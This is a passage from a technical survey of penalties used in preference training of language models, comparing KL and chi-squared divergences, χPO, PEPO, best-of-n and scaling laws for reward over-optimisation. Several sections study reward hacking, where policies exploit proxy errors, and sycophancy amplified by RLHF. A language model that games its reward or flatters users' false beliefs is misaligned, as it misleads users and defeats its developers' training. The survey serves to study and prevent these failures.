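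If both responses come from recent policies, as in the bonus algorithm with the bonus removed, the lower limit ℓ on u also matters. The learner produces each response at least ℓ times as often as π0 does, so the factor becomes K/ℓ. The table gives upper bounds on both factors for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Penalty | One response from π0: K | Both from recent policies: K/ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 1 | 1/(1 − η) if η < 1, otherwise no bound |
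| Mixed chi-squared | ½ | ½·e^η |
| u log u − log u | e^η | (1 + η)·e^η |
| Reverse KL | e^η | e^(2η) |
| Forward KL | 1/(1 − η)² if η < 1, otherwise no bound | (1 + η)/(1 − η)² if η < 1, otherwise no bound |

The argument carries over best to strongly convex penalties, including pure chi-squared, as long as one response comes from π0. Without responses from π0, pure chi-squared becomes risky once η reaches 1, because the learner can assign a response zero probability and then never receive the feedback that would correct its estimate. The KL term in mixed chi-squared prevents this by keeping every response's probability above zero, although the guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially with η.

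Comparing the rows at equal η favours mixed chi-squared because it needs a larger η to move the policy equally far. In the rare-response example, it needs η = 35 to reach the policy that reverse KL reaches at η = 3. With one response from π0, η·K is then about 17 for mixed chi-squared and 60 for reverse KL, so mixed chi-squared still has an advantage, but a smaller one than at equal η.

Forward KL preserves poorly rewarded responses well, but it has no bound above η = 1 because a small reward error can make a rare response extremely common. Greedy sampling may still work under forward KL, since an overestimated response would soon appear in many comparisons and the learner would correct the reward estimate. The argument above does not account for this feedback.

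## What a fast rate says about true reward

The fast rates in the earlier sections describe how quickly a policy approaches the best penalised score, but users care about the answers, not the penalty. Each penalty also sets its own target, so a 1/ε rate under reverse KL and a 1/ε rate under chi-squared measure distance from different optima. To compare them, we have to convert both to unpenalised reward.

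### Converting to plain reward

Write r(π) for a policy's average true reward and D(π) for its divergence from π0, so that J(π) = r(π) − D(π)/η. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π_c any policy we would like to match. Rearranging the definition of J gives

r(π_c) − r(π̂) = J(π_c) − J(π̂) + [D(π_c) − D(π̂)]/η.

J(π_c) is at most J(π*), and D(π̂) is never negative, so

r(π_c) − r(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + D(π_c)/η.

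The term in brackets is the regularised suboptimality, which the fast-rate theorems bound. The last term comes from the penalty and shrinks only with a larger η, not with more data.

If no response is more than C_cov times as likely under π_c as under π0, then D(π_c) is at most log C_cov under reverse KL and at most (C_cov − 1)/2 under half chi-squared. For C_cov = 10 and η = 3, the penalty D(π_c)/η is therefore up to 0.77 under reverse KL and 1.5 under half chi-squared. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first bound is nearly useless and the second rules out nothing, even if the learner has found the best penalised policy exactly.

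To guarantee a plain loss of ε, we can allow ε/2 for each term. Reverse KL then needs η = 2·log C_cov/ε, and half chi-squared needs η = (C_cov − 1)/ε. The sample count in the offline rates is proportional to η/ε, so substituting these values changes its dependence on ε from 1/ε to 1/ε². The table shows the resulting sample counts for C_cov = 10. We calculated these figures from the bounds, leaving out constants and log N; the papers do not report them.

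| Penalty | Allowed loss ε | η needed | Sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 46 | 920, times coverage |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 | 460 | 92,000, times coverage |
| Half chi-squared | 0.1 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Half chi-squared | 0.01 | 900 | 180,000 |

The chi-squared learner still needs no pessimism, and its formula has no separate coverage factor. But η now depends on coverage, which makes the sample count about 2·C_cov/ε², so a comparison policy that π0 covers ten times worse needs about ten times as many samples.

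### Whether the theorems survive a large η

Zhao and colleagues state their offline theorems for "sufficiently small" ε without specifying how small ε must be for a given η, and here η grows as ε shrinks. The upper bounds still hold, because the squared-error bound for strongly convex penalties applies at every η and the pessimistic argument for reverse KL does not restrict η.

However, the fast formula is no longer the best one for reverse KL. The lower bound for reverse KL contains the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε², and at a target of ε/2 the required η exceeds the crossover at 2/ε whenever C_cov is above e. Ji and colleagues call this the weak-penalty regime, where the loss falls like 1/√n. For ε = 0.1, the fast formula gives 920 and the ordinary one gives 400, again before the coverage factor.

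That coverage factor is a more serious problem, because it describes the best penalised policy rather than π_c. At η = 46, the best penalised policy may put nearly all its probability on a response that π0 gives once in a million samples, even though π_c never changes any probability by more than a factor of ten. The coverage factor in the converted theorem would then have to account for that rare response.

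The older linear argument does better here. Suppose that the lowered estimate r̂ in KL-PCB is at or below the true reward everywhere. Since π̂ is the best policy for r̂, we get

r(π_c) − r(π̂) ≤ E over π_c of (r* − r̂) + KL(π_c‖π0)/η.

The bound includes only errors on π_c's responses, so the sample count depends on how well the data cover π_c. The count scales as 1/ε², as it does in the worst case for every other method that targets plain reward. The bound also keeps improving as η grows, because the explicit pessimism alone protects the learner.

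### A fast rate can hide a slow one

The slowdown appears even when we compare π̂ with the best penalised policy at a fixed η, so an ambitious comparison policy is not its only cause. Small moves away from that policy barely lower the penalised score, but they can lower the plain reward by more, because the policy does not maximise it.

In the rare-response example, π0 gives the only good response 1% of the time, and reverse KL at η = 3 raises this to 17%. If the learner underestimates the good response's reward by 0.1, the policy gives it only 13% of the time. The penalised score falls by 0.0018, while the plain reward falls by 0.038, about twenty times as much. Reducing the error to 0.01 makes the penalised loss about a hundred times smaller but the plain loss only about nine times smaller. So a run that has converged by the penalised score may still give noticeably fewer good responses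 than it should.

However, 1/ε² is a worst case. When the good response leads by a wide margin, the loss caused by the penalty falls much faster than the bound does. In the same example, a policy that always gives the good response has C_cov = 100, and under reverse KL the bound on the loss falls to 0.01 only at η = 460. But η = 9.2 is enough to give the good response 99% of the time. The bound is close to the actual loss when rewards nearly tie. If the good response leads by only 0.02, reverse KL needs η = 230 to give it half the time, which brings the loss down to 0.01.

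### Why reverse KL fails to contain reward errors

Huang and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) judged policies by plain reward from the start. They study reward over-optimisation caused by too little data. The reward model may be accurate on the responses that π0 usually gives but wrong on others, and training then moves the policy towards responses where the reward model is wrong. They ask whether the data are insufficient or DPO uses them inefficiently.

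Let s² be the average squared reward error under π0, which the preference data do control. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error can exceed the average error under π0 by at most

s·√(2·D_χ(π)),

where D_χ is half chi-squared. So the chi-squared divergence measures how far an accurate fit under π0 carries over to another policy. KL does not measure this. Suppose a policy puts 1% of its probability on a response that π0 gives once in a billion samples, and leaves the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.15, but D_χ is about 50,000. If the reward model overrates this response by 1, s is about 0.00003, too small for anyone to notice in the data. The policy's average error is 0.01, which the formula reproduces exactly.

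A chi-squared penalty therefore grows with the possible damage. Subtracting D_χ/η from s·√(2·D_χ) leaves at most ηs²/2, however far the policy moves. The squared-error identity gives the same ηs²/2. Under reverse KL without pessimism, nothing comparable cancels the error on the learned policy's own responses, so the guarantee for DPO needs all-policy coverage.

### A construction where no η works for DPO

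Huang and colleagues support this with a small problem, with four responses and n comparisons, in which a safe policy is easy to find. The safe response has reward ½, and π0 gives it half the time. The ordinary response has reward 0, and π0 gives it nearly half the time. The other two responses are rare, each with probability 1/(2n). One of them has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the learner is told this but not which is which.

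For large n, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. DPO's policy is proportional to π0·exp(η·r̂), so once η reaches 2·log n, the bad response has at least about half of the probability. The learner loses at least about ¼ against a policy that always gives the safe response, which has a density ratio of only 2. More data does not help, because the rare responses become rarer as n grows.

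With this one prompt, a developer could keep the loss small by choosing a smaller η. At η = log n, the loss is only about 1/√n. So the full proof adds a second prompt, on which the safe response leads by only log 2/(2·log n), and a small η leaves the policy too close to π0 to benefit from that lead. Averaged over the two prompts, the loss is at least 1/16 if η is 2·log n or more, and at least 0.043/log n if η is smaller. The second bound falls below 0.001 only when n reaches about 6 × 10¹⁸.

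The table gives the actual losses on the two-prompt problem when the learner has picked the wrong reward function. They come from solving the formulas for each penalty. DPO uses the η that is best in hindsight, while the mixed penalty, half chi-squared plus KL, uses η = √n.

| Comparisons n | DPO: η | DPO: loss | Mixed penalty: η | Mixed penalty: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.025 | 32 | 0.010 |
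| 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.0057 | 1,000 | 0.00006 |

A thousand times more data cuts DPO's loss by a factor of about four. The mixed penalty does better because it can use a large η without giving much probability to the bad response. At n = 1,000,000 and η = 1,000, the bad response gets 0.025% of the probability.

The construction is a fair objection to reverse KL with a plain reward fit, but not to reverse KL in general. KL-PCB would subtract more than the whole reward range from the two rare responses, because the data there do not distinguish between the candidate rewards. It would subtract nothing from the safe response, so it could use any large η.

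Huang and colleagues also show that a popular fix, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, fails on the same problem. The term rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely, but the two candidate policies give identical probabilities to every response in the data, so the term cannot distinguish them. Earlier guarantees for this method assume that the set of possible policies or rewards is convex, which is not true of neural networks.

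### χPO and its guarantee

Their method, χPO, is the variant of DPO described earlier. Its link function, which converts a density ratio u into an implied reward, is β(u + log u) instead of β log u, where β = 1/η is the penalty coefficient. It also clips the difference in implied reward between two responses to twice the reward's range in either direction.

The guarantee concerns plain reward. For every comparison policy at once, the loss of χPO is, up to constants, at most

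A·√(C/n) + C/η + η·A²/n,

where C is the average density ratio over the comparison policy's own responses and A collects the size of the policy class and the range of the rewards. The middle term is the bias from penalising the comparison policy, and the last term is the over-optimisation that remains. With η = √(Cn)/A the two balance, and about A²·C/ε² comparisons are enough for a loss of ε. This is the rate that the conversion gave for chi-squared. χPO therefore needs only single-policy coverage. Since the bound also covers π0 itself, which has C = 1, χPO should never end up much worse than the model it started from.

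This is weaker in practice because the best η depends on C, which the developer does not know. Setting η = √n/A works for all comparison policies, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with C², so at C = 10 it is ten times what the best η requires. Huang and colleagues prove that a single η achieves the better rate against every comparison policy, but say they do not know how to choose it from data.

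A also contains e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R, because the sigmoid is flat at its ends. The sample count therefore grows like e^(4R), which is a factor of 55 at R = 1 and about 485 million at R = 5. This is much faster than the e^R growth in the two-stage analysis of reverse KL. The policy class must also contain the best penalised policy and keep all implied rewards within a known range.

A second algorithm avoids that last requirement. It fits an ordinary reward model and then optimises the policy with a smoothed chi-squared penalty, the average of π/(π0 + τπ) over the policy's responses. The smoothing constant τ caps the penalty on any response at 1/τ. The policy step uses unlabelled prompts, which are easy to collect.

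The guarantee under single-policy coverage depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, the natural target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues give two problems in which π0 covers this policy with a ratio of at most 2, but every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, however much data it has. The data must also cover the opponents, or the learner cannot identify the strongest one. For this setting they offer an iterative version of χPO, whose guarantee requires π0 to cover a nearly strongest opponent to each policy.

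### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline.

| β (η) | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (20) | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 (20) | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
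| 0.05 (20) | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 (200) | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 (200) | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 (200) | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings better. With β = 0.005, DPO collapsed while χPO stayed above 50%.

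Comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO, though. Its penalty has a curvature of 2 at u = 1, compared with 1 for reverse KL, and making a response ten times as likely takes about five times as much extra reward as it does under reverse KL. Huang and colleagues' plots show that the χPO policy stayed much closer to π0 at the same β. The table includes no DPO run with a larger β, which would also have stayed closer. The experiment therefore does not settle whether χPO would beat DPO if a developer tuned β separately for each, but it does suggest that χPO is safer for a developer who cannot tune carefully.

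### Replies and later tests

The main reply is that χPO's guarantee assumes the responses in the dataset came from π0, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. If another model wrote the data, the chi-squared divergence from π0 no longer indicates where the reward fit is reliable.

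Their alternative, PEPO, gets its pessimism from disagreement between models:

1. Split the preference data into several parts.
2. Train a separate DPO-style model on each part, as a small add-on to the same base model.
3. Give each response its lowest probability under any of the models, after a correction for each model's scale, and rescale.

A response that only one model is likely to produce gets a low probability. Rescaling over all possible responses is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models are to produce it. If the lowest probabilities sum to 0.1 over all responses, about 30 draws produce an accepted response 95% of the time. For long answers the sum could be far smaller, so a version that needs less compute applies the minimum token by token instead.

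Barla and colleagues prove that when prompts and responses form a finite table, PEPO needs only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of the data's source. The scale correction needs the same prompt to appear in several parts of the data, which will rarely happen with real prompts. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the chi-squared approach to private training and noisy data.

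Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tested χPO independently in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with β = 0.01 and asked GPT-4 to compare 512 summaries with those of the model before training. They also tested their own method, SquaredPO, which uses f(u) = ½(log u)².

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
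| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

As in the Pythia experiment, χPO degraded much less than DPO with longer training, and DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, within the margin of error. No method ever won more than 52% of comparisons with the untrained model, so the test shows how well each method avoids damage but little about improvement. After one epoch, the three methods scored nearly the same on two general benchmarks, with length-controlled win rates between 29.2% and 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

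SquaredPO's robustness is hard to explain by its penalty. The curvature of ½(log u)² is negative once u exceeds e, so the penalty on a rare response that becomes common is tiny. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 67% gives a divergence of about 0.6, compared with 13 under reverse KL. By the reasoning that favours chi-squared, SquaredPO should over-optimise badly.

Pipano and colleagues instead explain it through displacement, DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers. Displacement also occurs in Huang and colleagues' construction, where DPO with a large η moves probability from every response in the data to one outside the data. Pipano and colleagues argue that f should reach its minimum at u = 1 or above, whereas u log u reaches it at 1/e. This condition cannot be the explanation, because subtracting (u − 1) from u log u moves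 the minimum to exactly 1 without changing the divergence or DPO's loss.

Their other explanation is more plausible. SquaredPO behaves like DPO with a coefficient of β/u, so the penalty on a preferred answer strengthens as the answer's probability falls. In their runs, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in DPO's first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. None of the theorems above describe this effect of the training process, because they assume that the learner reaches the optimum of its objective.

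## When the reward itself is wrong: tails, correlation and over-optimisation

The guarantees so far cover only errors that come from limited data, which are also the errors that the χPO method of Huang and colleagues targets. Reward models also make errors that more data does not remove. For example, raters may prefer flattery, or the network may score strange text highly. In this section the learned reward, called the proxy reward, is r̂ = r* + Δ, where r* is the true or "gold" reward and Δ is the persistent error. A similar question about the penalty is how much a policy can gain from Δ alone.

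### How much error a policy can exploit

For reverse KL, the earlier formula for the best penalised score answers this. If Δ is treated as the reward and t takes the place of η, the best score is log E_π0[e^(tΔ)]/t. Every policy therefore satisfies

E_π[Δ] ≤ (KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[e^(tΔ)]) / t, for every t > 0.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. If the errors under π0 are normal with mean zero and variance σ², choosing the best t gives an upper bound of σ·√(2·KL). If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential, E_π0[e^(tΔ)] is infinite for every positive t and the inequality gives no bound.

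Chi-squared needs much less. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz limit, σ·√χ² with χ² as the full chi-squared divergence, holds whenever the errors have a finite variance.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is x^(−3) for every x above 1. The average error under π0 is then 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. A policy raises the probability of errors above 10,000 from 10^(−12) to 1% and rescales everything else. Errors in that group average 15,000, so the proxy reward rises by about 150. The KL divergence is

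0.01·log(0.01/10^(−12)) + 0.99·log 0.99 ≈ 0.22,

while the chi-squared divergence is 0.01²/10^(−12) = 10^8. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the change moves its average by at most 0.01. The table repeats this calculation for rarer and larger errors.

| Errors above | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | Proxy gain | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^(−12) | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 10^8 |
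| 10^6 | 10^(−18) | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 | 10^10 |
| 10^8 | 10^(−24) | 0.0001% | 150 | 0.00004 | 10^12 |

At η = 3, the top row has a gain of 150 and a KL penalty of 0.07. Its half chi-squared penalty is 17 million. Under the half chi-squared penalty, no policy can have a net gain above ησ²/2, about 1.1.

The reason is again the curvature of f. Moving a unit of probability to responses that become u times as likely adds about log u to the penalty under reverse KL and about u under chi-squared. In the example, errors above x have probability x^(−3), so log u grows only like log x while the gain grows like x. The same reasoning gives a condition for each penalty, calculated here from the definitions.

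| Penalty | What limits the gain from errors |
|---|---|
| Total variation, Jensen–Shannon, forward KL | The errors must be bounded |
| Reverse KL | E_π0[e^(ηΔ)] must be finite |
| Power divergence with curvature u^(α−2), 1 < α < 2 | The moment of order α/(α−1) must be finite |
| Chi-squared, mixed chi-squared | The variance must be finite |

Forward KL fails even when reward errors are normally distributed, because moving 1% of the probability to an extremely rare response adds about 0.01/η to the penalty, however large the error on that response.

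### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty cannot prevent an extreme form of this when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0. For any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε. Their proof uses the same construction as the table. The result applies to language models because a model that writes token by token can produce any distribution over complete responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches a value no higher than its average under π0.

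The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not predict that training will find them. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think that both the reward and the KL divergence would probably grow, which might still improve true quality. They consider a cap on the KL divergence riskier because, once the proxy reward is large, a policy can hack the reward more severely by giving up some ordinary quality, with little loss of proxy reward.

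Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then its average under the best KL-penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In the closed form of that policy, the weight e^(ηr̂) equals e^(ηr*)·e^(ηΔ), so with independent errors the policy shifts the true reward exactly as it would with a perfect reward model for a given η. The errors only add to the KL divergence. If r* and Δ are both normal with variance 1, the true reward rises by √KL, compared with √(2·KL) for a perfect reward model.

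Independence between the error and the true reward is essential, even when the error is light-tailed. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores therefore come almost entirely from responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, so selecting for them gains little. The paper gives the limiting average true reward as 0, but these distributions give 1, because within that range a better response needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops increasing the true reward.

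Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and with Starling 7B, and scored 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia scores and the scores of the Llama responses looked roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had heavy tails. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 and the reward by about 0.02.

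This is decent evidence that these two models lacked the kind of tail the theorem requires. It is weaker evidence about rarer failures, since 16,000 samples would probably miss any type of response with a probability of one in a million. A search for adversarial text also finds gibberish more easily than fluent answers that the reward model overrates, which a policy can shift towards with far less KL.

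### What happens to true reward as KL grows

Measurements do show true reward falling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of responses provided the data for training and validating proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

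- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, which peaks at d = α/(2β),
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning, which peaks at log d = α/β − 1.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline set in later. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and the fitted formula predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the extra proxy reward came from errors in the proxy. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO already limits how fast the policy changes. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n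 to reach the same reward, so KL is a poor scale for comparing methods.

DPO-style methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates.

Independent light-tailed errors cannot explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the errors must depend on the true reward, but they allow that the proxies in the 2022 experiments might have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

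Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with variance σ², and a prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. After M comparisons, a policy within a KL budget of K can improve the average true reward by at most

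σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of the limit that depends on K is the Donsker–Varadhan bound for normal rewards. The other part holds because the best of N normal variables is at most about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean. Here N is at most about 2pM, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels do not change the limit. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and proxy that come within a constant factor of it.

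The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). Their largest experiment had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If comparisons for one prompt give no information about another, 2pM is 600, the budget is about 6.4, and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Four times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only about 10%.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the verdicts, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M, both for best-of-n and for reweighting the policy. However, it describes the true reward levelling off rather than falling. In the theoretical model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, so the proxy cannot generalise wrongly to them. The formula is useful for deciding how far to optimise,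 but it does not explain the harm from optimising further.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make an assumption about correlation instead of tails. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. In one of their examples, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. But a controller that maximises it makes autonomous cars block a highway on-ramp, so traffic on the highway moves faster while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

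Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. With G* and Ĝ as the gains in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

G* ≥ (1/r)·[Ĝ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r², so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward improves.

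For a language model, the linear policy under half chi-squared gives a stronger result than the theorem, although the paper does not state it. As long as no response's probability falls to zero, u = 1 + η(r̂ − r̄), where r̄ is the average proxy reward under π0, so the true reward on each prompt changes by exactly

η · Cov(r̂, r*),

with the covariance taken over π0's responses to that prompt. A positive covariance therefore guarantees an improvement, whatever the tails of the errors. The guarantee lapses once η is large enough for the policy to drop the worst-scoring responses. The covariance must also be positive within prompts, because a proxy that only recognises easy prompts gives the policy nothing useful to optimise.

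Under reverse KL the correlation has to hold for a different quantity. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that for any property g of a response, the KL-penalised policy changes its average by

Cov(g, e^(ηr̂)) / E[e^(ηr̂)],

again with averages under π0. They apply this to sycophancy, with g = 1 if the response agrees with a false belief that the user has expressed. When η is small, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When η is larger, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

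Suppose π0 agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Every correction has a proxy reward of 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 90% have a proxy reward of 0.3, and the 10% that are especially charming have a proxy reward of 1. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.37, but that doesn't make a weak penalty safe. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees, calculated from the formulas.

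| η | Reverse KL | Half chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 49% | 40% |
| 5 | 61% | 34% |
| 10 | 94% | 32% |

At η = 10, however, the chi-squared policy has an average proxy reward of only 0.66. Reverse KL reaches the same reward at η = 4.3, where it agrees 55% of the time. Chi-squared still does better in this comparison, but it too would agree more than half the time once η exceeded 18. Best-of-n also agrees more often as n grows, with rates of 23% at n = 4, 56% at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64.

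Raters can introduce this kind of bias, and collecting more comparisons from them would then only estimate the biased reward more precisely. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured agreement on a substantial share of benchmark prompts, and that the reward gaps predicted which way behaviour moved. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The corrected policy is the closest in KL to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that are no more sycophantic than π0. The remedy requires a way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and it does not correct biases that nobody has identified.

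### Testing chi-squared against KL

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five settings, with five random seeds each and the best penalty coefficient for each method. In the RLHF setting, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The median true reward was 16.94 under chi-squared and 16.81 under KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without any penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs (0.27). Chi-squared runs varied less (0.07) and did well over a wider range of coefficients.

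In the other four settings, each action affects later situations, and what the penalty measured often mattered more than the choice of f. For a simulated insulin controller, penalising changes in the distribution of actions did not help under either divergence, but penalising changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters, reduced losses by about a third under both. The two approaches are the same for single-turn chat but could differ for agents that take many steps.

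These tests are consistent with the earlier χPO results, in which chi-squared mostly protected against badly chosen settings. They show that a penalty is essential but provide little evidence that chi-squared beats a well-tuned KL penalty on language models. Neither set of results contradicts the tail argument, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails.

### Best-of-n and reward hacking

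Best-of-n limits every density ratio to at most n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what this limit achieves when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε under π0. They compare best-of-n with a policy whose average density ratio, over its own responses, is C. With rewards between 0 and R, the loss is at most about

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √n·ε.

The C/n term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The √n·ε term rises because a larger sample also includes more responses that the reward model overrates. At the best n, the loss is of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-n cannot do better. The best possible loss for any method is of order ε. At ε = 0.01, these two losses are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants and C.

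Their alternative samples from the half chi-squared policy without any training:

1. Draw n responses from π0 and score them.
2. Use the scores to estimate the threshold λ that makes the probabilities sum to one.
3. Draw responses again, and accept each with a probability proportional to its density ratio u.

The chi-squared limit on u makes this method practical. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 10, u is at most 11, so a few dozen draws usually suffice, whereas under reverse KL u can reach 22,000. The method attains the optimal order of loss, and its guarantee does not get worse as n grows, because η controls the strength of optimisation and n affects only the accuracy of the sampling.

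The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-n used n = 8,192, and the chi-squared method used its best η.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini: chi-squared | Mistral-7B: best-of-n | Mistral-7B: chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
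| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented the damage caused by the weakest reward model. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did as well or better, even though n was not tuned. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the rewards were simply right or wrong. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over correct answers has the same density ratio on all of them, and they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case.

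Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for evaluating policies by win rate instead of average reward, since people usually provide only comparisons. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two responses from π0. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but a large n still causes reward hacking. They propose drawing n responses, keeping the top 1/M by proxy reward, and returning one of those at random. This approximates the best policy under the f-divergence with f(u) = max(u − M, 0), which is zero until a response becomes more than M times as likely as under π0. The amount of reward hacking then depends on M and stays limited as n grows. They also prove that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate.

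Win rate is bounded, so it hides how bad the responses in the tail are. A disastrous response and one slightly worse than its rival each count as one loss. If 1% of responses are disastrous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point. Win rate therefore suits ordinary chat better than settings where a single response can do great harm.

### Bounded rewards, early stopping and ensembles

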